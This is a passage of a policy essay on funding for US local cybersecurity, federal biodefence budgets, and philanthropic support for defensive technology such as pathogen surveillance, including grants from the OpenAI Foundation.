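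The administration also proposed cutting CISA's budget by $707 million for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Congress has not yet enacted full-year funding for CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, which has relied on temporary funding. The House Appropriations Committee took up its Homeland Security bill in June (*Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Labor, Health and Human Services*, 2026), and the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its own bills on 16 November. A December proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would extend temporary funding to 19 March 2027. It includes full-year money for veterans and military construction, but not for Homeland Security.

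Temporary funding normally continues at roughly the previous year's rate, so Congress has in effect postponed the cut. But an agency that may lose $707 million in the spring will be reluctant to hire before then.

### Who left, and what replaced the lost services

Under the fees announced for October 2025, a local government with a budget below $25 million would pay $1,495 a year for MS-ISAC membership, and larger ones would pay more. About 2,000 local governments had signed up by the end of September, compared with close to 19,000 members before the cuts. Robert Beach, who sits on MS-ISAC's executive committee, told Cybersecurity Dive that membership would not return to its old level.

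The drop from 19,000 to 2,000 members overstates the loss. The old total included local governments, hospitals, utilities and other bodies, and many localities were waiting to see whether their state would buy a membership covering all of them. CIS also offered discounted or free memberships to those in severe difficulty, and planned to continue essential services for a month or two to members that had not paid.

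John Gilligan, who heads CIS, said about a third of states were on the way to joining, while two-thirds found it too expensive. He didn't say how many of the first group wanted statewide membership rather than the cheaper kind, which covers only state agencies. A county in a state that bought the cheaper kind would still have to pay for its own membership.

The March cut had already reduced MS-ISAC's outreach, its annual meeting and some of its work on threats. Lower membership can also weaken the service for those who stay. A school district that leaves stops receiving warnings, and the remaining members stop learning about the attacks it sees. Gilligan expected at most a small drop in quality, but he said this before anyone knew how many members would leave.

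Some states have their own programmes. New York began offering counties free protection for their computers in 2022, and Texas set up a state Cyber Command in 2025 with about $135 million for its first two years. Both states planned these programmes before MS-ISAC's federal agreement ended, so the programmes are only partly a response to the cuts. New York and Texas are also large and rich, while a small state has to spread the cost of a round-the-clock operations centre over far fewer taxpayers.

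The federal government still provides some money. FEMA is providing $7.6 million for a national training and preparedness effort led by the University of Texas at San Antonio, according to *Grant Helps Users Prepare for Cyber Events* (gHale, 2026). Training helps towns that have staff to train, but it doesn't provide round-the-clock network monitoring.

### What Tennessee got for $21 million

Tennessee received about $21 million over the four rounds and kept only 5 per cent for administration. According to Darby, the programme protected 89,684 local government computers and other devices and trained 21,236 local employees. Much of the protection was endpoint detection and response, software that monitors each device for signs of an attack and can disconnect the device from the network. The state also paid for firewalls, recovery systems and outside technicians for places with no computer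 staff.

The grants would have come to about $234 per device if all the money had gone on devices, but the real figure is lower because they also paid for the training and equipment. Tennessee bought shared services, which suited small towns because they didn't have to compare products or run them. Several places had no such protection beforehand, and Darby said they could not have afforded it, so most of the result probably would not have happened without the grants.

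The software requires a subscription, however. At an assumed $60 a device, protecting the same machines for another year would cost about $5.4 million, slightly more than Tennessee received in an average round. A new grant of that average size would therefore all go to renewing existing protection, leaving nothing for places still without it.

Darby also reported a 19.2 per cent rise in security "maturity" among the 208 Tennessee organisations that completed the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review every year from 2023 to 2025. The review is a questionnaire in which organisations assess themselves on a scale from 1 to 7. The average score among the 208 rose most for detecting attacks, from 2.98 to 4.05.

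On that scale, 3 means an organisation has a documented policy, 4 means it has partly documented its standards or procedures, and 5 means it is putting them into practice or has formally accepted the risk. The average organisation had therefore moved from having a policy to writing down how to carry it out. Organisations that fill in the same form three years running may be unusually keen, and the questions changed in 2025. The scores are believable evidence that these organisations became better prepared, but not that attacks became rarer or less damaging.

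Darby's testimony does not compare incidents before and after the grants, or between towns that received help and similar towns that did not. No public evidence yet shows that either federal programme reduced successful attacks, or that ending MS-ISAC's funding increased them. These effects are hard to measure partly because a town without monitoring may never notice a break-in, so a grant that works can raise the number of incidents the town reports.

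The evidence may become more limited. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Grant Funding* notes that FEMA's June bulletin also dropped the requirement for grant recipients to complete the Nationwide Cybersecurity Review. FEMA may introduce another assessment, but its results would not be comparable with the earlier data unless some organisations completed both. New York should get better data from a 2025 state law that requires local governments to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

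### The case for leaving it to the states

DHS called the MS-ISAC work it cut in March redundant and said it no longer served the department's priorities. There was some overlap with CISA. CIS's guide lists both CISA and CIS services for scanning for vulnerabilities, analysing malicious files and running exercises, but it lists no CISA service for monitoring a local government's network traffic.

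Beach said that more than 90 per cent of the state and local threat intelligence CISA distributes came from MS-ISAC. He has an interest in defending the organisation, but if his figure is even roughly right, CISA was mostly passing on MS-ISAC's information instead of duplicating it. Gilligan argued that local governments' willingness to pay the new fees proved the services were not redundant. That is reasonable evidence about the governments that paid, but it is weaker evidence about the majority that did not, since a town may value a service it can't afford.

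The administration has said the staff losses were necessary to return CISA to its original mission. Helping local governments seems to fall within that mission, since they run water systems, schools and emergency services that hostile governments attack. *Congress Can Strengthen State and Local Cybersecurity in One Bill*, from the technology policy institute ITIF, proposes a clearer division of work in which CISA leads operations and incident response, while MS-ISAC concentrates on sharing information and supporting local governments.

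CISA also said that ending the agreement would strengthen accountability and "shared responsibility nationwide". This argument is stronger than the one about duplication. States can raise taxes, their residents gain most from safer local services, and a third of states were preparing to pay once federal money stopped. Some of the federal subsidy had probably been replacing money that states would otherwise have spent. But the other two-thirds were not preparing to pay, and an attacker would look for counties in those states.

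Most states begin their budget year on 1 July, so the August rule reached them after they had set their budgets, which made it harder for them to take over the cost. A government that wants states to take on a cost could announce the change two years ahead and reduce its own share in steps.

### Choices for the next programme

In early December 2026 neither programme had a long-term successor. The PILLAR Act would extend the grant programme's authority to 2033, but it had not passed the Senate. Senators had introduced legislation with the same end date, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026). Warner's bill had gone to committee. A separate schools bill would authorise $10 million a year for two years (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026), or less than $800 a year for each of the country's roughly 13,000 school districts. Any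 of these bills that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

In June, local government associations asked the Senate for $300 million for one year of grants, slightly more than the programme's past annual average. Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still pressing for renewal in November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

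Warner's *Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would make MS-ISAC membership free for every state and local body that applies, at a cost of $50 million a year. If a serious attack costs a local government $500,000 on average (an assumed figure), the programme would pay for itself by preventing 100 such attacks a year, or one for every 190 members if it has 19,000 members. Nobody knows whether it would achieve this, but the bill would at least require annual reports on membership and significant incidents.

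Free membership makes most sense for warnings and shared reports, because sending a warning to one more county costs almost nothing and the county may send useful reports back. A fee makes more sense for services that use staff time or software licences, at least for members that can afford it. A big city would then pay for its own device monitoring, while a rural water district would get both the warnings and the services free.

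The U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting Information by Local Leaders for Agency Resilience Act* (PILLAR Act) would stop the recipient's matching share from rising further and hold it at 40 per cent for a single applicant. From fiscal 2028, the share would fall to 35 per cent for applicants that had, by October 2027, introduced multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) for the critical infrastructure they are responsible for.

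With a 40 per cent local match, $60 million of federal grants supports $100 million of work. But if the towns that drop out are the least protected, the extra $40 million goes to places that needed it less. The discount for multi-factor authentication has a similar weakness, because it rewards applicants that can act quickly. A match that started at zero for the smallest places and rose with local budgets would keep most of the local money without excluding those places. Darby asked Congress to lower the match and keep it stable.

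A long authorisation also does not guarantee funding. Congress usually authorises a programme in one law and funds it in another, and the PILLAR Act makes every grant "subject to the availability of appropriations". The programme could be authorised for eight years without a county receiving any money. The 2021 law was more useful to local governments because it set aside all four years' money at the start. Warner's bill would provide its $50 million automatically each year, though a later Congress could repeal it.

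Even steady funding would arrive slowly if the grant process stayed the same. FEMA announced the fiscal 2024 grants in September 2024, and Wisconsin Emergency Management was accepting applications for its share until 30 October 2026, nine days after the emergency PHP patches. Darby asked for a separate fund that could approve urgent requests in days. A county could use such a fund to pay outside engineers for a week to find and patch its servers, and use the ordinary grants for the subscriptions and staff it needs every year.

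## Keeping biodefence funded between pandemics

Protection from biodefence fades more slowly than protection from security software, which a county loses almost as soon as it stops paying. A country that stops paying for biodefence may notice nothing for ten years, and then find that its vaccines have expired and the people who knew how to make more have left.

### What quiet years cost

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US health department, runs the Strategic National Stockpile, an $11.9 billion reserve of drugs, vaccines and equipment. Much of it expires and needs replacing even if nobody has used it. Retesting drugs can extend some expiry dates, but only for a time.

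When research produces a new medical countermeasure, the stockpile's replacement costs later rise. ASPR's Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to develop countermeasures and buys the first batches through a fund called Project BioShield, and the stockpile later takes over the buying. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that replacing these products will cost $126 million in fiscal 2025 and $947 million in fiscal 2029. The stockpile's entire budget for 2026 was $1 billion, which also has to cover storage, staff, flu drugs and nerve-agent antidotes. If that budget doesn't grow, ASPR will have to let some products expire without replacing them, and a manufacturer with no other customer may stop making them.

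Vaccine factories also need funding between pandemics. ASPR has contracts with makers of seasonal flu vaccine, who could produce 660 million doses' worth of antigen (the ingredient that trains the immune system) within six months of receiving a new virus strain. These companies sell seasonal vaccine every year, so their machines and staff stay in use.

A plant that mostly stands idle is a riskier investment. In 2012 the government began paying for standby capacity at several sites, including one in Baltimore run by Emergent BioSolutions. When Emergent started making Covid vaccines there, quality failures led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine, according to congressional investigators. ASPR's estimate of future needs includes annual production runs, which would test standby plants and add to the stockpile.

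Surveillance means testing people and animals when few of them are ill. In spring 2025, while bird flu was spreading among American cattle, only ten farmworkers appeared to have been tested since March, according to federal figures cited in KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity*. With so little testing, a virus that began spreading between people might first have been noticed through a rise in hospital cases.

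Companies rarely fund biodefence on their own. Suppose a vaccine against a rare virus costs $800 million to develop and would earn its maker $3 billion in an outbreak. If the chance of an outbreak is 2 per cent a year, the expected earnings are $60 million a year. A company that could earn 10 per cent on its $800 million elsewhere, or $80 million a year, won't develop the vaccine. If the vaccine would also prevent $100 billion of damage in an outbreak, its expected value to the public is $2 billion a year. Few hospitals or individuals will buy it in advance, and once an outbreak starts it is too late to begin the research. Governments are therefore almost the only buyers, along with a few foundations and international funds such as CEPI.

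### Emergency money and what follows it

The largest sums for American biodefence have come from emergency laws.

| Emergency | Money that followed | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | The health department's bioterrorism budget rose from about $300 million to about $3 billion in a year | Grants to prepare hospitals fell from about $500 million in 2003 to $240 million in 2026 |
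| Ebola, 2014 | $5.4 billion, in December 2014 | The government moved about $510 million of it to Zika in April 2016 |
| Zika, 2016 | $1.1 billion, seven months after a request for $1.9 billion | The money was a single payment, with no permanent programme behind it |
| Covid-19, 2020 | More than $10 billion for vaccines in 2020 alone | Congress dropped a $15.6 billion package from a spending bill in March 2022 and took back about $27 billion of unspent relief money in 2023 |

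Emergency spending falls outside the normal budget limits, so Congress can approve it without cutting anything else. But this also means it does not increase the normal budget, so when the money runs out, the programmes it paid for have to compete with everything else for permanent funding.

Biodefence funding usually has a fixed purpose and often an expiry date. A health department with two years of funding hires people on two-year contracts, and some of them start looking for other jobs after the first year. If the department spends slowly and carefully, the unspent money looks like a surplus that Congress can use elsewhere.

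Attention to biodefence fades between pandemics. J. Stephen Morrison, who runs global health work at the think tank CSIS, describes a cycle of "crisis followed by complacency" in CSIS's *Financing Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). Successful prevention makes this worse, because its cost appears in the budget every year while the outbreaks it prevents go unseen.

Rebuilding lapsed capacity then costs more than maintaining it would have. Suppose a vaccine plant costs $20 million a year to keep ready, and $300 million and two years to rebuild. Closing it for five years saves $100 million. If only the rebuilding bill is counted, closure saves money on average when the chance of needing the plant in those years is below a third. But if a two-year delay in a pandemic would cost the country $10 billion, keeping the plant is worthwhile at any chance above about 1 per cent. A budget office that counts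 only the plant's own costs will close it too readily.

### The normal budget since 2023

Apart from the emergency money, ASPR's main countermeasure budgets have been fairly steady. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026).

| Fiscal year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (requested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA research and development | 950 | 1,015 | 1,015 | 1,050 | 760 |
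| Project BioShield | 820 | 825 | 825 | 850 | 725 |
| Pandemic flu | 328 | 328 | 308 | 308 | 308 |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 965 | 980 | 980 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 3,063 | 3,148 | 3,128 | 3,208 | 2,793 |

The total rose by 5 per cent between 2023 and 2026, less than prices did, so the normal budget has slowly lost value but hasn't collapsed.

This happened although the main preparedness law, now called the Protecting Americans from All Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA), had expired in 2023. Congress passed the law in 2006 and renewed it in 2013 and 2019. Reiling (2026), who works for a coalition that campaigns for global health research, describes the failed attempts to renew it again. A Senate bill advanced in mid-2023, but House Republicans and Democrats introduced rival versions. A bipartisan health package that would have renewed the law fell apart in late 2024. Many of the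 law's powers have since depended on temporary extensions attached to spending bills.

BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile have indefinite legal authority, so the lapse did not close them. It mainly leaves agencies and suppliers facing uncertainty and working under rules that Congress last revised before Covid. On 24 November 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced another renewal bill, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026). Like the cyber grant bills, it has only until early January to pass.

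### What the government says it needs

In July 2026 ASPR estimated that four health agencies would need $66.9 billion to develop, buy and maintain civilian countermeasures over fiscal 2025 to 2029. If budgets stayed at the level the President requested for 2026, the agencies would fall $33.5 billion short.

BARDA accounts for most of the gap. Its staff estimate that it needs $33.2 billion from 2027 to 2029, compared with $5.3 billion if funding stays flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The flat figure uses the President's request of about $1.8 billion a year, but Congress gave BARDA's three programmes about $2.2 billion for 2026, which would be $6.6 billion over three years. Correcting the BARDA and stockpile figures narrows the overall gap by about $2 billion, but it remains very large.

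ASPR made the estimate without regard to competing priorities, and put BARDA's needs for 2027 at $13.7 billion. Three months earlier, ASPR had presented the President's budget request of about $1.8 billion for that year. BARDA would struggle to spend six times its usual budget well in one year, because it would need more contract staff, trial sites and manufacturers.

The estimate also depends partly on how much Congress has provided before, which makes it a poor measure of danger. ASPR reduced its figures for one anthrax vaccine, one smallpox vaccine and two Ebola treatments because the earlier figures did not match past budgets or current manufacturing levels.

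Prashant Yadav, a medical supply expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CIDRAP that the document lacks a cohesive plan and that agencies with overlapping duties cannot set clear priorities. This is a serious weakness because Congress will almost certainly provide much less than $66.9 billion, so legislators need to know what the next $1 billion would buy.

### What Congress has decided

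For fiscal 2026, the President asked for $2.83 billion for ASPR. Congress provided $3.69 billion and rejected his proposals to cut BioShield and end hospital preparedness grants. He proposed both changes again for 2027.

The House Appropriations Committee's *Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) lists an extra $105 million for countermeasures and $184 million for readiness programmes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). But R&D World reports that the same bill would cut the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response by $44 million overall, hospital preparedness by $237 million and the CDC by $1 billion. The bill could leave the country with more vaccine but fewer hospitals and health departments ready to use it.

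The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 9 June along party lines, according to NACCHO's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Labor-HHS Bill* (2026). The Senate committee followed with its own version in November, but neither had become law by early December. The health department was running on temporary funding due to end on 11 December, which a proposal in the House would extend to March.

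Two outbreaks in 2026, of hantavirus and of Ebola in Africa, gave Congress a reason to do more. Dunn cited new Ebola strains when he introduced the PAHPA bill. But there is no clear evidence that either outbreak led to new biodefence funding, and the House committee's summary of its funding increases mentions neither disease.

The Ebola outbreak also shows how late countermeasure development can start. The licensed vaccine and treatments work against one species of the virus, Zaire. Under ASPR's July plan, BARDA will begin developing countermeasures against another species, Bundibugyo, as needed during the outbreak response.

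### Cuts made on purpose

Both parties say they want PAHPA, so inattention explains why it lapsed. The largest cancellations of 2025 were deliberate decisions that the government announced and defended.

The Biden administration had agreed to pay Moderna up to $766 million to develop vaccines against pandemic flu, with an option to buy doses. The vaccines used mRNA, which carries instructions for the body's cells to make a harmless part of the virus. Developers can change those instructions quickly when a virus mutates. Rick Bright, a former head of BARDA, told KFF Health News that making an updated vaccine in eggs or cells can take ten months. Relying on eggs is also risky when the flu kills chickens, because the egg supply could fall.

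The Trump administration cancelled the contracts in May 2025. A health department spokesman, Andrew Nixon, said further investment was not "scientifically or ethically justifiable" and cited harm from Covid mRNA vaccines, but named no published analyses. In response, KFF Health News cited a trial of more than 30,000 people in which serious side effects of Moderna's vaccine were rare. A study of 2.5 million people who had received Pfizer's vaccine found about two cases of heart inflammation per 100,000, compared with 10 to 105 per 100,000 among people who caught Covid.

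The critics have much stronger evidence on safety. The safety studies don't show how well Moderna's flu vaccine would have worked in a pandemic, but that uncertainty was a reason to finish testing it. The government still has older kinds of bird flu vaccine. Critics warned in 2025 that these were based on an outdated strain, though ASPR says it has since produced some that closely match circulating viruses.

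In August 2025 the health department went further and began closing 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. It said these vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections and that it preferred methods that keep working as viruses mutate. Covid vaccines did become worse at preventing infection, but continued to protect against severe illness, which matters more in a pandemic.

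The administration has put $500 million into vaccines made from whole, inactivated viruses. KFF Health News reports that researchers had largely abandoned this approach by the 1980s because it caused seizures in children. The government's leading candidate gave broad protection in laboratory tests, and ASPR says it was ready for mid-stage human trials in early 2026. It may succeed, but funding several vaccine platforms is safer than relying on one.

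Research priorities may be changing too. Press reports in early 2026 said that the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a major federal funder of such research, was turning from biodefence and pandemic preparedness towards diseases that already affect Americans. The shift is defensible, since those diseases kill people every year. But NIAID's earlier work on a related coronavirus helped Moderna design its Covid vaccine within days.

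ASPR's figures show funding for countermeasure research at the National Institutes of Health, NIAID's parent body, rising from $2.9 billion in 2025 to $3.5 billion in the 2026 request. But these totals include work on tuberculosis and drug-resistant infections, so NIAID could shift its priorities without changing the total.

The 2027 request would also cut about $415 million from BARDA's research and BioShield, while adding about $325 million to run a reserve of ingredients for essential medicines. The reserve would help if foreign suppliers stopped exporting, but not against a virus for which no medicine exists.

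The administration justifies ending hospital grants by arguing that states should take over work that the federal government duplicates. ASPR has also been helping states build their own stockpiles. Local stocks can reach patients sooner, and states know their own risks, but a central stock can be much smaller. If an anthrax attack could strike any one of 50 cities and would require a million courses of antibiotics, a central stock would need a million courses, while separate city stocks would need 50 million in total.

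Beth Cameron, a former White House biosecurity official, told CSIS in December 2025 that the United States was less prepared for a biological threat than at any time since before the September 2001 attacks. No public measure of readiness can confirm or refute her claim. The budget lines in the table don't show a comparable fall, but they leave out lost staff, cancelled projects and cuts to global health programmes, which were a large part of her complaint.

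### Money that can outlast attention

In 2004, Congress gave Project BioShield about $5.6 billion up front for ten years, so that companies could count on a buyer. It later moved part of the money to other uses, and returned to annual funding when the ten years ended.

Mandatory funding continues each year unless Congress changes the law. This makes it less likely to lapse through neglect, but legislators looking for savings can still cut it. The Prevention and Public Health Fund, created in 2010, was meant to provide $2 billion a year, but in 2012 Congress cut $6.25 billion from its future budgets to help pay for doctors' fees. In 2022 the Biden administration proposed $88 billion of mandatory funding for pandemic preparedness over five years, which Congress did not provide.

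A programme's funding is easier to see and defend when it has its own budget line. Pandemic flu has one, worth $308 million in 2026, and $280 million of that never expires. Emerging diseases have only a $10 million allocation for an unknown "Disease X", which the 2027 budget request would remove. GHTC (2026), the coalition for which Reiling works, wants $775 million a year for BARDA's work on emerging diseases, which has relied mainly on emergency laws for funding. Some of the coalition's members could benefit from that money, but the contrast with flu supports its argument. A line for one disease can also tie money to that disease when another becomes more dangerous, so a line for whole families of viruses would be safer.

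An international panel set up for the G20 group of large economies instead proposed a target of spending 0.5 to 1 per cent of countries' security and defence budgets on biosecurity, surveillance and fast countermeasures. On US defence spending of roughly $900 billion, that would be $4.5 billion to $9 billion a year. A country could meet the target by relabelling existing spending. Amanda Glassman, a panel member, told CSIS that results matter more than spending targets.

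An endowment would pay for biodefence out of investment income. The British foundation Wellcome has funded medical research this way for decades, but no large country appears to have endowed its biodefence. At a 4 per cent payout, the $27 billion of relief money that Congress took back in 2023 would have yielded about $1.1 billion a year, roughly BARDA's research budget. But a government already in debt would in effect be borrowing to invest, and a later Congress could spend the fund.

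Subscriptions suit products that doctors should keep in reserve. In 2022 England's health service began paying a fixed fee of up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how many doses it used, so the companies get a steady income without having to encourage overuse. The UK later expanded the scheme. GHTC supports a similar American bill, the PASTEUR Act, which has not become law. Subscriptions pay only for existing products, so early research still needs grants. Buyers can meet part of that need by committing, before a product is ready, to buy it.

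None of these arrangements would have saved Moderna's contract, because funding was already available. Only the terms of the programme can protect against a sudden change of policy. Congress could require an independent scientific review before an agency cancels a large contract, or could name the technologies that BARDA must support, as GHTC proposes for mRNA. But if Congress names a technology, BARDA may have to keep paying for it after something better appears.

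The Senate Appropriations Committee has suggested a milder check. Its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* directs agencies to consult the committee at least four weeks before announcing actions on programmes for which it has given instructions. It also asks for monthly lists of continuing grants that are more than two weeks late, which would help legislators notice when funding stops unannounced.

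Defences with everyday uses rely less on politicians to protect them, because people miss them when they are gone. BARDA already prefers to find emergency uses for products that hospitals buy anyway, and has supported burn treatments and antibiotics that doctors use in ordinary care. It also pays some manufacturers to hold extra stock, which they can sell before it expires if they have other customers.

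Ventilation, filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can reduce the indoor spread of many airborne infections, including ones nobody has identified yet. American school districts spent some of their Covid relief money on ventilation, and Belgium passed a law in 2022 requiring places open to the public to monitor their air. Filters need replacing, so a one-off grant may not be enough.

But the yearly bill is easier to justify. Suppose clean air costs a school $50 a year per pupil and saves it $40 through fewer absences among staff and pupils. A biodefence programme would then have to pay only the remaining $10, and the school would have its own reason to keep the system running.

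## Using philanthropic money for defensive technology

A donor could cover the school's remaining $10. It might be better to fund a test of whether cleaner air really saves the $40, since few school boards would pay for an experiment that mostly helps other schools. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, awarded the University of Pretoria $754,525 to study far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that may kill airborne germs without harming people in the room. If far-UVC fails, the grant-maker loses a small part of its budget, while a minister who had backed it might have to explain the loss to parliament.

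Other projects are at an even earlier stage. Gates Foundation's *The Center for Disease Dynamics, Economics & Policy, Inc* (2026) records a $508,000 grant to study whether factories that make mRNA vaccines for animals could make human vaccines for poorer countries in a pandemic.

Private money can also move quickly. Fast Grants, which the economist Tyler Cowen and the technology founder Patrick Collison helped set up in April 2020, promised Covid researchers a decision within 48 hours and eventually gave out more than $50 million. By comparison, Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund can take 26 weeks to reach a contract.

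Donors can also pay for things that nobody lobbies for. For example, no association lobbies Congress on behalf of the future victims of a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) makes a similar case for open scientific datasets, some of which no single institution has enough reason to fund.

Some defensive programmes are too expensive for almost any donor. The vaccine programme that Glennerster and colleagues costed, for example, needs $60 billion up front. Philanthropic funding can also stop suddenly. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed about $160 million by September 2022, some of it to pandemic preparedness. His exchange collapsed that November, and the fund's staff resigned, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. And if a donor chooses badly, voters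 cannot remove them.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest new donor is the OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company OpenAI. A restructuring in October 2025 left the foundation with a 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion. The title of *Is OpenAI’s new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* gives a later value. The foundation has initially committed a combined $25 billion to two programmes, one for curing diseases and one for AI resilience. OpenAI declined to give a timetable, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

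On 24 March 2026 the Foundation's chair said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that it expected to invest a first instalment of at least $1 billion over the next year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Under resilience, Taylor listed biosecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on children. Zaremba, who leads the resilience programme, added cyber defence in June and said it would concentrate on organisations with few resources of their own.

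| Area | Announced by early December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | $100 million, mainly for Alzheimer's; over $125 million for open health data | Grants announced |
| Jobs and the economy | $250 million | Initial commitment |
| AI resilience | Over $130 million | Being finalised in June; one biosecurity grant of $17.2 million since made public |
| Communities | $100 million | Grants announced, $40.5 million of them before March |

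The community figure combines two funds. The OpenAI Foundation describes the first in *Update on the People-First AI Fund* and announces the second, which went to 163 non-profits, in *Supporting Communities* (2026).

The identifiable grants since March total roughly $300 million, more than eight months into the year. If the Foundation has awarded the rest of the $130 million, the total is about $415 million. Only about $240 million of the identified grants count towards the $25 billion, or 1 per cent of it. These figures are for awards, and recipients may receive the money in instalments. The Foundation does not appear to have named any recipient of a cyber grant.

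The company's own gifts are easy to confuse with the Foundation's. The company made the $1 billion cyber commitment in OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* and chose the 14 projects in OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One of those projects, run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an international system for sharing warnings about biological threats from AI, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used to make bioweapons*.

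One billion dollars a year may be too little. An American private foundation with $130 billion in assets would normally have to pay out 5 per cent of them, or $6.5 billion, each year. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity and has no such duty. Fortune (2026) reports that an advisory board convened by OpenAI urged the company to give its non-profit much more money.

On the other hand, billions are hard to give away well. Coefficient Giving began in 2014 and did not direct more than $1 billion in a single year until 2025. In June the OpenAI Foundation still had no executive director, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Waiting could also leave more to give if OpenAI's shares rise, but they may fall, and a defence that arrives after the attack is worth much less. The Foundation could reasonably start at $1 billion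 if it also published a schedule for reaching, say, 5 per cent by 2028.

### What $17.2 million buys

The only biosecurity grant with public details went to SecureBio, a non-profit that looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs. SecureBio sequences the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for specific known pathogens, so it might detect an engineered virus that ordinary tests would miss.

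The method takes fourteen days from sample to result. SecureBio plans to cut that to three within a year, mostly through faster transport, automated laboratory work and quicker data processing. If cases double every three days, a warning eleven days earlier comes when there are about one-thirteenth as many infections. The grant also pays for swabs in three more cities and for supplies. The laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week, but has run well below that because the materials are expensive.

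SecureBio's grant is a good use of philanthropic money because it tests a specific claim and will show governments what a larger system might cost. It did not come especially quickly, as SecureBio first discussed its work with someone at OpenAI in May 2025, more than a year before the grant. The grant also lasts only a year, which is all SecureBio asked for. A system able to protect a whole country would need far more money, and a quick warning achieves little if hospitals and health departments cannot act on it.

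### Other funders, and defensive acceleration

Coefficient Giving backed SecureBio earlier. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures lists a $3.43 million award to SecureBio in February 2025 and $450,000 to Brown University's Pandemic Center in March 2025. Coefficient Giving has since listed sequencing-based detection as outside its current priorities, though it may still fund it. The change may be sensible, especially if another donor has arrived, but it shows why a project should not rely on a single donor.

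Sentinel Bio, a smaller foundation, focuses on preventing biological catastrophes. It has supported IBBIS, a Geneva organisation that offers free software that checks whether an order of synthetic DNA contains part of a dangerous pathogen. The Hewlett Foundation is funding a study of whether AI models' test scores reflect what people can do in a real laboratory (UVA School of Data Science, *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*).

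AI developers and philanthropists also jointly finance a fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million in grants to 11 recipients, including a project to detect biological threats. The organisation that first managed the fund closed, and the Forum, an industry body, took over.

Donors can choose among such projects by following Vitalik Buterin's idea of defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Air filters clearly qualify, since they protect people and give attackers almost nothing. Programs that find software flaws are a harder case, because they help whoever runs them first. It is also not yet known how far training can improve an AI model's defensive skills, such as detecting attacks, while barely improving its offensive ones. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026),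 from the AI developer Thinking Machines, offers credits for testing this.

Buterin's giving began before he coined the label in 2023. His Balvi fund gave $15 million to the University of California, San Diego, for research on airborne disease. In January 2026 he set aside about $45 million in cryptocurrency to spend over several years on open and secure software, hardware and biotechnology. The start-up investor Entrepreneur First has run a programme called def/acc for founders of defensive companies. The phrase also appears in corporate announcements such as OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which offers vetted developers access to a biology model.

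### Grants, prizes and shares

A grant pays for work before anyone knows the result, so the donor bears the risk of failure. This suits SecureBio, which could not hire staff or buy materials on the promise of a later reward.

A prize moves that risk to the competitors. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the philanthropist Wendy Schmidt funded a $1.4 million competition for cleaning oil from the sea. The winner, Elastec, recovered about 4,670 gallons a minute, more than three times the previous industry standard. As in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, judges could measure the results. But prizes favour teams that can afford to work unpaid.

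Buying shares suits defensive technology that customers will eventually pay for. The company raises money without going into debt, and the investor can reuse any profit. In 2019 the Gates Foundation bought $55 million of shares in BioNTech to support work on HIV and tuberculosis. The next year BioNTech developed a Covid vaccine with Pfizer. Commercial investors also back defensive start-ups. In 2025 the company OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio. But owning shares gives a donor a reason to favour products that sell over those that will never earn a return, such as a free library.

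### Promising to buy

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product at a set price if someone makes one that works. Companies hold back from building factories when they fear that buyers will force the price down once the factories are paid for, and the commitment addresses that fear.

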